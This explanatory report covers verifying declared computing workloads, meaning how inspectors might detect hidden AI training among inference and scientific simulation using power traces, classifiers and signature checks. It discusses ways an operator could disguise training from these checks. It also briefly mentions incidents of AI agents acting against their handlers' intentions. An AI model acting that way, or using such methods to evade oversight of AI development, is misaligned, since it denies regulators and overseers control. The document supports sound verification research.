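# Telling hidden AI training apart from declared commercial and scientific computing

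## What inspectors would have to tell apart

Workload verification means checking, from outside, what job a computer is doing. Proposals to limit the training of advanced AI models, by law or by treaty, have created interest in it. Such a limit would leave many large computers running, because they also do work that few people want to forbid. For example, an operator might declare a site with 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips on which modern AI runs, and let inspectors count them. The operator might say that the chips serve a chatbot by day and forecast the weather by night. The inspectors would have to find out whether this is true, and in particular whether some of the chips are training a new model.

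The chatbot is a realistic part of the example because a halt to building stronger models would not switch off the existing ones. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out, people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

### One machine, several jobs

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is computing that changes the weights. The machine runs the model on examples, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The long first stage, on a huge body of data, is called pre-training. Later, usually shorter stages also count as training because they change the weights. These include fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement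 learning, which rewards good outputs.

Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, without changing its weights. A traditional scientific simulation has no trained weights. A weather program, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells, uses physical equations to calculate how wind, pressure and temperature in each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this for the minutes after that.

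An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many multiplications and additions at once, and all of these jobs are made up of those operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the core of the problem, because a large training run and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic at the level of the chip. An operator can switch jobs by loading different software, without changing the building. The nearest historical comparison is the uranium centrifuge, which can enrich fuel for a reactor or, if run for longer and in another configuration, material for a bomb.

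### Kind, match and amount

Inspectors checking a declared computing site may want to know whether a machine is training a model, whether it is doing the declared job and nothing else, or how much undeclared computing could have run. Discussions often fail to separate these questions, although a method that answers one can be useless for another.

To enforce a ban on training, inspectors would have to determine what kind of computation a machine is running. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a strict ban that allows monitored machines to run only inference from permitted models. Lui contrasts this with limiting training to an agreed number of operations, which would let some training continue but which Lui considers arguably harder to check.

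Limits of that sort usually take the form of a compute threshold. A training run that exceeds a stated number of arithmetic operations triggers a duty to register, report or submit to an audit. US Executive Order 14110, for example, temporarily required reports on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Because smaller runs are legal under such a rule, a verifier needs to know how much compute a run used, not just that a machine is training.

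If companies must declare their computing, inspectors have to determine whether it matches what was declared. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their workloads and the GPU-hours each one took. Such a log is useful only as far as inspectors can verify that the machines ran the listed workloads and nothing else.

Confirming that a machine did only its declared work also establishes what kind of work it did. If the declared work was inference, for example, the machine did no training. But establishing that a machine did no training does not confirm its declaration, because it may have run a different model from the one declared.

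The amount of hidden computing matters even under a ban, because no check is exact. Suppose that inspectors can account for all but 5% of the capacity of the 10,000-accelerator site. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators 90 days, or 5.4 million accelerator-days. If the site uses H100s, hiding 5% of them for a year would provide 182,500 accelerator-days, about 3% of that total. A regime built on the threshold could probably tolerate that gap, but it would be harder to reconcile with a ban, since it leaves room for a year of forbidden training on 500 accelerators. At a site of 100,000 accelerators, the same 5% would supply about a third of a threshold-sized run in a year. Scher and Thiergart also expect advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many places,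 to let separate sites pool their hidden capacity.

Inspectors therefore need not identify every job. In what Heim and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, someone adds up the computing that a site performed or could have performed. The operator then tries to show that verified, permitted work left too few chip-hours for a violation. But an honest operator's chips often do more arithmetic than their jobs require, because recomputing an intermediate result can save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips executed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest operator could present hidden work as a surplus of this kind.

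The amount of computation does not reveal its type. In their study of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues consider only how much computation ran. They also have to assume that the declared work took place, because a power meter alone cannot confirm it.

### The customer and the state

The difficulty of detecting hidden training depends on who is hiding it. A cloud customer is an easier case because it rents accelerators and controls only the software. The cloud company owns the chips and the network, and for billing it already records how many accelerators the customer used and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge those records highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer could reshape a job to mislead readings of power use, network traffic or chip activity, though this would probably reduce its performance. The cloud company can therefore act as the verifier itself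 or pass its records to one. This works less well when the cloud company and the customer are close, and some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do.

A state controls the building, the machines and the code, so telemetry (the readings a chip reports about itself) reaches the verifier through the suspect's own hardware and software. Kimpson and colleagues note that trusting these readings would require tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring firmware (low-level chip software that can prove what it is), neither of which exists yet. A state also has money to spend on cheating. Scher and Thiergart think that many of the visible differences between training and inference could disappear if the operator accepted slower training, and that such an operator could afford an extra cost of about 20%. The verifier must therefore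 rely on what it can bring or negotiate: sensors outside the chips, a trusted computer for rerunning samples of the declared work, and inspection rights.

Even a state must appear compliant if it wants to train a forbidden model and keep the benefits of the agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Verification is useful against such a party, but no sensor will help against an operator that does not mind discovery, because it can expel the inspectors.

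### Classifiers and signature checks

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two ways of using outward traces such as power draw. In their default approach, the verifier runs a wide variety of jobs on its own accelerators, labels the recorded traces, and fits a classifier, a statistical model that sorts new traces by type of job. It then applies the classifier to traces from the operator's machines. The operator's chips, software and model designs may differ from those in the verifier's examples. The operator can also disguise its work in ways the verifier did not think to include.

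The alternative to a classifier is to record a signature of the declared work on the operator's own machines. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the machine is running, say, inference on one particular model, and record its power draw or other traces as it runs. After that, they check that the machine's activity stays close to this signature, without looking at the code again. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this the signature check and stresses that it needs no examples of forbidden work. It is also harder to fool, because hidden training would have to look like one specific declared job, whereas it could evade a classifier by looking like anything other than training.

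The drawback is that inspectors must see the code at least once, and again whenever the operator introduces a job with a new signature. Scher and Thiergart hope to reduce this problem by recording jobs on harmless inputs, because they expect a model answering questions about sport to look, from outside, very much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. Kimpson adds that a dishonest operator may try to corrupt the recording, and that even a recording made honestly can leave out a declared job by mistake.

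The classifier looks better suited to cloud companies than to treaty verification. A cloud company tends to offer few hardware configurations and can make labelled recordings on each, as Heim and colleagues propose, so unfamiliar chips are mostly not a problem. A verifier facing a foreign state lacks this advantage and has more reason to accept the burden of checking signatures. The choice also depends on the rule being enforced, because a classifier identifies the kind of workload, while a signature check tests whether a workload matches the declared one.

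The weather forecast complicates both methods, because a classifier must have learned what weather programs look like and a signature check needs a recording of each one the site uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways round the problem. The operator could move the simulation to chips that do not specialise in AI, or do the forecasting with a neural network so that methods for checking AI work apply to it. For work that is not sensitive, inspectors could use methods that do not protect confidentiality. A weather service might well agree to the last option, but a nuclear weapons laboratory presumably would not.

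Whichever approach the verifier takes, it compares a score with a cut-off and can make two kinds of error: a missed detection, when training passes as permitted work, and a false alarm, when the test flags permitted work. Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a site does only permitted work and each of its 10,000 accelerators is tested once an hour, a 1% false-alarm rate will produce 2,400 false alarms a day. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Between states, an alarm may lead to a demand to read code that a government guards closely.

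Repeating a test would correct only some of its errors, because they are unlikely to be random. If they were random, a test that missed half of the individual readings would still have many more chances to detect a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for months, and a verifier could wait for several flags close together before raising an alarm. But a disguise that works in one minute will probably work in the next, and an unusual but innocent weather program may set off the alarm every night. A detection rate from a laboratory therefore means little unless we know what disguise, if any, was used in the test.

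### From a proposal to a practical question

Shavit's 2023 paper set out much of the idea in its present form. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcript would have produced the saved weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Shavit mainly wanted to tell permitted training from forbidden training, and the plan would rule out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs had taken place. It depended on security features that many chips already sold lacked.

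A year later, Heim and colleagues asked what could be verified from the records that cloud companies already keep. They treated a workload's type and the amount of computing it uses as separate things to verify, and thought both were probably feasible to verify for large-scale pre-training and inference. They conceded that classifying a workload gets harder when a customer actively disguises it.

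In 2025, Baker and colleagues examined the harder case of a state determined to conceal its violations. They divided verification into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres. Their analysis covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because smaller violations could be lost in statistical noise. They found plausible ways to verify compliance, but expected that a state could still get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors until research had made substantial progress.

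In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced models, which would require these methods. Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harms, but their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists verification technology among seven areas in which the United States should prepare. By August a small group of engineers was working on such technology, and Perrigo (2026) profiled them for TIME in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models, after incidents in which AI agents had acted in ways their handlers did not intend. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments have so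 far refused.

If they changed their minds soon, the tools would not be ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He

 thinks working verification would let the data centres turn back on.

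## How training, serving and scientific simulation differ inside the machine

Training, chatbot serving and weather forecasting share the same basic arithmetic, but they differ in numerical precision, what they keep in memory, what the chips send one another and how the work repeats. Some of these differences follow from the mathematics of the job, so an operator cannot remove them and still do the job. Others are only common practice, and engineers are already changing several of them for reasons unrelated to inspection.

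### One training step

Throughout a training run, the machine repeats a short cycle called the training step. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides this step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update. Inference has only a forward pass.

The forward pass runs the model on a batch of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by a matrix of weights. Every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses this standard estimate. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token.

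The backward pass starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One produces the gradients for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore needs about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Together, the two passes take 420 billion operations per token in the 70-billion-weight model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the backward pass's extra arithmetic as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, because it consumes energy.

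A large training run usually keeps several copies of the model on different groups of chips, and each copy processes different examples. Before the weights are updated, the groups average their gradients. The gradients for 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and in the simplest arrangement each copy sends and receives at least that much in every step. This is why Heim and colleagues list high bandwidth between servers as a sign of large runs.

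The optimiser update then uses the averaged gradients to change the weights. Common optimisers of the Adam family also keep two running averages for each weight. The big multiplications use 16-bit or smaller numbers, but the optimiser usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many of its changes are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the 32-bit copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each, which makes 16 bytes per weight. Training the example model thus requires about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, plus room for intermediate results the backward pass needs. The finished model needs 140 gigabytes.

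For each weight, an Adam update does about 14 operations and moves 28 bytes in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would make it electrically quieter than the rest of the step. If 64 Nvidia H100 accelerators trained the example model on half a million tokens per step, the forward and backward passes would take about 8 seconds at 40% of the chips' peak speed, while the update would take about 9 milliseconds at full memory speed. The update takes a much larger share of the time in a single-chip test with a small batch than it would in a big run.

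### Prefill and decode

Serving a model to users has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. It caches some intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

Decode makes poor use of an accelerator. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) explains that the chip has to load the entire model and the cache from memory for every token. With 16-bit weights, the example model requires the chip to read 140 gigabytes to perform 140 billion operations. At an H100's published speeds, the arithmetic would take about 0.14 milliseconds and the reading about 42 milliseconds. The model would need at least two H100s, which would shorten both times in proportion. Operators therefore decode for many users together, so that each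 weight is loaded once to produce one token for every conversation in the batch. Each conversation still has its own cache, and the caches of long conversations can fill the memory.

Many operators serve models in 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which take less time to load. The chips that hold one copy of a model constantly exchange intermediate results. Separate copies exchange little data, and serving has no step like the averaging of gradients in training. The timing of the work depends on when users send requests. Heim and colleagues expected the use of a chip's arithmetic units to stay fairly constant in training and to vary in inference.

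### Weather models and weapons codes

A weather or climate model stores a few dozen numbers for each cell of its grid, and at every time step it updates them from the values in that cell and its neighbours. These models have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can accumulate over many thousands of steps.

Each chip handles one block of the grid, so it needs only the edges of the neighbouring blocks. If a block measures 200 by 200 columns of air, its outermost ring contains 796 of the 40,000 columns, or 2%. In AI training, by contrast, averaging gradients involves every weight in the model. Some parts of a climate model require wider communication. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes a simulation in which the atmosphere and land can be calculated locally, but the ocean requires a solver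 that works across the whole grid. Each cell needs little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The simulation follows a regular pattern in which most steps resemble the last one, some computationally heavy parts such as radiation run less often, and the program writes its results to storage at fixed intervals of simulated time.

Nuclear weapons codes are secret, but the general methods are public. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States has released small stand-in programs for testing computers, including LULESH for hydrodynamics and Quicksilver for particle transport. Weapons codes use hydrodynamics because metals under extreme pressure flow like fluids, and they track the shock through a mesh of cells. As in a weather model, the cells exchange data with their neighbours, usually in 64-bit numbers, but the mesh may deform with the material. The length of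 the time step also varies, and all the chips must use the same one, so every step requires an exchange across the whole machine. Averaging gradients in training also requires a machine-wide exchange, but of many gigabytes instead of a few bytes.

Particle transport codes calculate where neutrons and radiation go. One method sweeps across the grid in many directions, and chips further along a sweep wait for results from those before them. Another, the Monte Carlo method, follows many random particle histories. The program looks up each particle's chances of a collision in large tables, so it reads from scattered places in memory. The particles also soon need different instructions, which accelerators handle badly. A code that alternates between hydrodynamics and transport has busy and quiet phases of its own, so a verifier could not treat a repeating alternation alone as a sign of training.

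### Arithmetic per byte

A job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a ridge point, the intensity at which its arithmetic and its memory would both run at full speed. Each second, an H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move about 3.35 trillion bytes, so its ridge point for 16-bit work is about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits jobs whose intensity is below the ridge point, and arithmetic speed limits those above it.

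Multiplying two square matrices of side 8,192, a plausible size inside a large language model, takes 2 × 8,192<sup>3</sup> operations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the two inputs and the result each move through memory once, the total moved is 3 × 8,192<sup>2</sup> numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 403 million bytes. The intensity is therefore about 2,700 operations per byte.

In decode, each weight is 2 bytes and accounts for 2 operations per request, so the intensity is about one operation per byte for each request in the batch. For the grid, *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) uses a simple update that takes 9 operations per new value. With 64-bit numbers, reading the old value and writing the new one moves 16 bytes if the neighbours' values are still on the chip, which gives 0.56 operations per byte.

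| Work | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Multiplying large 16-bit matrices (training passes, prefill) | about 2,700 |
| Decode for 64 requests, ignoring the cache | about 64 |
| Decode for one request | about 1 |
| Simple 64-bit grid update | about 0.6 |
| Adam optimiser update | about 0.5 |

Measured by arithmetic intensity, the forward and backward passes of training look like prefill, which an agreement would permit, and serving one user looks much like forecasting the weather. The optimiser update, the part of training with no counterpart in inference, has an intensity close to that of a simulation's grid update. An inspector who knew only the arithmetic intensity could not tell permitted work from forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore use the level of activity only to find work in a region typical of training, and add features of its timing to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

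Real programs also stray from the simple values. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) reports only about 11 operations per byte for decode with 64 requests. The Nvidia H20 chip used there has a ridge point of 74, so with memory at 80% of its top speed, the arithmetic units reach only 12% of theirs. According to *SPAD* (2025), very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit, and large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit. *Exploiting Task-Based Parallelism for the Red-Black Gauss-Seidel Method on 2D Grids* (2026) puts the intensity of a solver for that method, another standard grid calculation, at about 0.29.

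Some simulations do more arithmetic per byte. *Memory- and compute-optimized geometric multigrid GMGPolar for curvilinear coordinate representations* (2025) reports a fusion plasma solver that is not memory-bound. But its measurements come from conventional processors, whose ridge point works out to about 4.6, so the same intensity might still leave an accelerator's arithmetic units waiting for data.

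### Training that consists largely of generation

Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into the division between training and inference. The model first generates many attempts, called rollouts, at a set of tasks. A checking program or another model scores them, and an optimiser update then makes the successful attempts more likely. The next round starts with the updated weights.

The rollouts are inference, and they often take most of the time in each training step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own runs, which had shorter answers, the share was 49%, or 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens,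 and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. In an early stage of the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took only 23% of the time and changing the weights took 41%, but generation rose to 87% in the main run as the answers lengthened.

These are shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic can be very different. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, while training on it takes about 6N. If every generated token goes through training once, training accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic, even when the chips spend most of their hours on generation. Generation is slow because the chips wait for memory, and some finish early and sit idle until the longest answers are done. *History Rhymes* reports one case in which the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. The same run could therefore look like mostly training to an inspector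 who counted operations and mostly generation to one who counted chip-hours.

Inference takes up a larger share of the work if the system discards many rollouts or uses other models to produce and judge them. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes a small model that learns to suggest useful concepts to a second model, which then tries to solve the problems. In a typical 413-second step, the second model's attempts took about 300 seconds, judging them took 85, and updating the weights took about 10.

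How much this matters depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. The reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for its other training stages combined. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the opposite: 763 GPU-hours for the released reinforcement run and about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training. Both projects started from existing models, so these figures exclude the original pre-training.

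Rollouts differ from ordinary serving. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the training program has the whole batch of tasks at the start and can arrange them freely, whereas a public service must answer requests as they arrive. The same tasks also return in later rounds, the chips need new weights after each update, and the system keeps the probabilities of the generated tokens for training. A verifier might look for tasks that start together, a batch that shrinks as short answers finish, and regular deliveries of new weights. But these signs are weaker evidence of training than a backward pass on the same chip. Some systems put generation and training on separate chips, and Gholipour and colleagues mention one that uses idle serving GPUs for rollouts. An inspector who watched only those GPUs would correctly conclude that they were running inference. A ban on training would therefore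 have to state whether generating data for a training run counts as training.

### Forecasts from trained models

Weather forecasting increasingly involves training too. A neural network can learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, then produce a forecast without solving the physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from such a model in 2025, alongside those from its physical model. Running the trained network is inference, but training it requires the same forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates as training a chatbot.

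Having the operator forecast with a neural network, as Baker and colleagues suggested, can therefore add a legitimate training job to the site. A detector that flagged this job would correctly identify it as training but overstate its importance, because the job can be far smaller than the training runs that concern inspectors. GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, took about four weeks to train on 32 accelerators, or roughly 900 accelerator-days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 5.4 million accelerator-days, even on faster chips. A rule with a compute threshold could exclude GraphCast, but a ban on all training would need an exemption for it, and inspectors would then have to check that nobody misused the exemption.

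The same problem arises inside a simulation when a neural network learns to imitate a computationally intensive part of the physics and then replaces it. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) mentions such learned substitutes for phases that do not need full precision. The training examples often come from the original simulation, so a single declared project may include simulation, training and inference, perhaps on the same machine.

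### 64-bit results from low-precision units

Numerical precision is a less reliable way to tell scientific computing from AI than it once seemed. In 2024 Heim and colleagues suggested counting a chip's operations by precision, because low precision is common in AI and rare in most scientific computing. Since then, it has become practical to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software on the low-precision units built for AI.

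The leading method, the Ozaki scheme, resembles long multiplication. It splits each 64-bit number into several short slices, turning one matrix into several matrices of short numbers. The chip multiplies these low-precision matrices without rounding errors, and the software scales the results and adds them up. In the first version of the scheme, *s* slices require *s*(*s* + 1)/2 matrix multiplications. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to use seven 8-bit slices instead of eight, which cuts the multiplications from 36 to 28.

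Emulating 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit operations takes extra work but can still save time, because AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic so much faster. Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia report that emulated matrix multiplication is up to 2.3 times as fast as the native 64-bit units on one current Nvidia product and up to 13.2 times as fast on another. Their software switches back to the native units when emulation would be unsafe or slower. According to Agullo and colleagues, Nvidia's standard mathematics library already includes emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication, and native 64-bit hardware is becoming a secondary feature of many accelerators.

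The effect on weather models should be small for now. Agullo and colleagues consider emulation most attractive for large, dense matrices and much less so for programs limited by memory, as most grid calculations are. But calculations in quantum chemistry, for example, can rely on large matrix multiplications, and emulating these would use the same units as 8-bit AI inference. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) also describes extensions of the method to 4-bit units and to Fourier transforms, which are common in physical simulation.

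Low-precision activity is becoming weaker evidence of AI. Heavy use of the native 64-bit units is still evidence against training, because training a large model on them would waste most of the machine's speed.

### What the mathematics fixes

Training by definition changes weights, and the usual methods need a gradient for every weight they change, so a backward pass must follow the forward pass. When all the weights change, the backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, however, most of the original weights stay fixed and the machine can skip their gradients, so the backward pass needs little more arithmetic than the forward pass.

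Chips that train one model together must share the updates they compute from their separate examples. They do not have to do this after every step, and methods for training across distant sites do it much less often. Chips that run a grid simulation together generally have to exchange data at every step, because physical effects pass from each cell to its neighbours and the usual methods need the neighbours' values to update each cell.

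Current chatbots generate tokens in a fixed order during decode, but the amount of arithmetic per byte can vary. In speculative decoding, which Gholipour and colleagues list among the ways to speed up rollouts, a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. The chip then does more arithmetic each time it loads the weights, as it does in prefill.

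Operators choose number formats largely out of habit. The European weather centre, for example, moved the atmospheric part of its main forecast from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021. Operators also choose batch sizes, how often the optimiser updates and when a simulation saves its output. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to use chips steadily and exchange little data with the Internet, but warned that these signatures would change with algorithms and hardware. Reinforcement learning has already weakened both expectations, because chips wait for the longest answers to finish and models may use outside tools during their attempts.

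The most direct sign of training would be a change in the model's weights. Heim and colleagues thought an operator would find it hard to avoid writing to the memory that holds them, but that no method yet existed for observing this. The observer would have to know what that memory contained, because a weather model also rewrites large parts of its memory at every step.

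## Observations of supercomputers and clouds whose users hid nothing

No method yet exists for watching the weights change, so inspectors would have to infer training from indirect traces such as power draw. Supercomputer centres routinely record many such traces, and researchers have tried for more than a decade to use them to identify which programs a machine is running, mostly to save energy, find faulty jobs or catch misuse. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) mention a case from 2014 in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation computer.

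No users in these studies tried to hide a job. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded evasion, and researchers tested disguises only later, in the laboratory. The accuracies therefore apply to honest users, and the same methods would probably be less accurate against a state trying to hide AI training.

### Scientific codes and the current they draw

In *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, Nazor, Hsu and colleagues (2014) collected 255 power traces from 13 programs on four kinds of hardware. They found that a short statistical summary of a trace, which they called a signature, could accurately capture how a program uses power.

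Copos and Peisert tried a similar idea on a working machine, a rack of 36 nodes (servers) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. One sensor on the rack's power supply recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each. Two finished too quickly to analyse. The researchers cut the recordings of the other ten into eight-second stretches and fitted a classifier to them.

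The classifier's precision (the share of its identifications of a program that were correct) and recall (the share of the program's data that it recognised) varied widely between programs. Both were 100% for three programs, including a simulation of fusion plasma. These three also used more of the machine than most of the others. But the classifier recognised only 3% of the data from a program that solves equations by the conjugate gradient method, which it often confused with a program that drew an almost constant current. It recognised all the data from a sorting program, but it also labelled stretches of most other programs as sorting, so only 17% of its sorting labels were correct.

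A production rack usually runs several jobs at once, and a single sensor measures their total. Copos and Peisert simulated this by summing recordings. Accuracy fell as they added more programs, and false alarms increased more than missed detections. Heavy programs were still identifiable. With ten others running, the classifier identified one engineering code with about 93% precision and recall. This is encouraging for inspectors because a large training run is also a heavy program.

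The addition is a fair approximation at Berkeley, where each node runs one job at a time. It may not be on a single server, because jobs that share hardware can interfere with each other, as Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. Granados, Probst and colleagues note in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* that the earlier signatures describe a whole trace and cannot recognise a new combination of known programs. They proposed dividing each trace into phases and matching these separately, and tested this on 388 traces from 21 benchmarks.

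Köhler and colleagues repeated the Berkeley experiment on one IBM server in their laboratory, measuring power at the wall socket 200 times a second. They used six of the same benchmarks, fitting the classifier on four runs of each and testing it on two. When each program always ran in the same configuration, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98%. In a second experiment, they used another implementation of the programs and varied how many parallel processes each one ran. The score fell to about 84%, and most of the errors involved the sorting program and the one with the steady current. Giving each configuration its own label improved the result.

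Power signatures could also distinguish the two implementations of the same benchmarks, with a score of 88%. A signature therefore depends partly on how a program is written and configured, not just on what it calculates, so a classifier would need examples of many variants. A substitute program would be less likely to pass a signature check, but an honest operator who changed the number of processes might set off an alarm.

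Both experiments give good evidence that scientific codes leave recognisable traces. But they ran the programs on conventional processors, so they are weak evidence of how those traces look on the accelerators an agreement would cover.

### Twenty-six neural networks at MIT

For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on TX-Gaia, a machine with 224 nodes and two Nvidia V100 GPUs per node. The jobs trained neural networks to recognise images, process language or analyse graphs. They fell into 26 classes, many of them closely related. Nine classes were versions of a single image network, U-Net.

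The classifiers used seven readings that each GPU reports about itself, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Each example contained 540 samples taken over about one minute. The best accuracy in identifying the network was 93% when the minute came from the middle of the job and 83% when it was the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first minute is harder to classify because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whichever network follows. They do not report which networks the classifiers confused.

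The test may have been easier than it looks. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several GPUs, so together they produced more than 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues do not say that they kept all the recordings from one job together. If a job's recordings were split between the training and test data, the classifier could score well by recognising a job it had already seen.

Even so, one minute of simple readings was often enough to tell a U-Net from a slightly larger U-Net, which is a finer distinction than a ban on training would require. But every labelled job was a training run, with no inference or simulations in the data, so the 93% accuracy does not measure how often a classifier would mistake a weather simulation for training.

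### A year of jobs on Summit

The largest of these studies used Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit had 4,626 nodes, each with six V100 GPUs, and recorded more than 100 measurements per node every second, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) used Summit's power records from 2021.

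Nobody had labelled these jobs, so Karimi and colleagues had an algorithm group about 200,000 of them by the shape of their power curves. They averaged each job's power over ten-second intervals and across all its nodes, then compared the curves by their level and by the size and frequency of their swings. This produced 119 usable groups containing about 60,000 jobs. The other 140,000 fitted no group, or belonged to groups that were too small or too mixed to use.

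A classifier then had to assign jobs to these groups. It was right 93% of the time with 17 groups and 86% with all 119. Karimi and colleagues also fitted it to the first months of data and tested it on later jobs from groups it already knew:

| Months of data used for fitting | Accuracy over the next week | Next month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 | 79% | 81% | 66% |
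| 6 | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 | 87% | 92% | 49% |
| 11 | 76% | 58% | not tested |

Karimi and colleagues consider these results high, but over three months the classifier put between a third and a half of the jobs in the wrong group. The 49% is the least certain of these figures, because a year of data allows only one test with nine months for fitting and three for testing. More data did not prevent the decline. Karimi and colleagues planned to look for new groups every three or four months, with a person deciding which to add. An inspectorate would probably need a similar routine, and would have to keep the operator from slipping a forbidden job into the examples of normal work.

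They also tested whether the classifier would mark a job as unknown if its group was missing from the fitting data, which is close to what a signature check has to do. It did so in 82% to 91% of cases, so 9% to 18% of the unfamiliar jobs passed as familiar even though nobody had tried to disguise them. These jobs came from the 119 tidy groups, and the 140,000 jobs outside those groups might have been harder to handle.

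The groups sort jobs by power pattern rather than by program. Most machine learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs fell into the same broad category of compute-intensive, high-power jobs. Its narrower groups may separate the two fields, but Karimi and colleagues do not report whether they do. Averaging power over ten seconds also removes detail that could help. In the 64-accelerator training example, one step took about 8 seconds, so averaging would largely erase the power pattern that repeats with each step.

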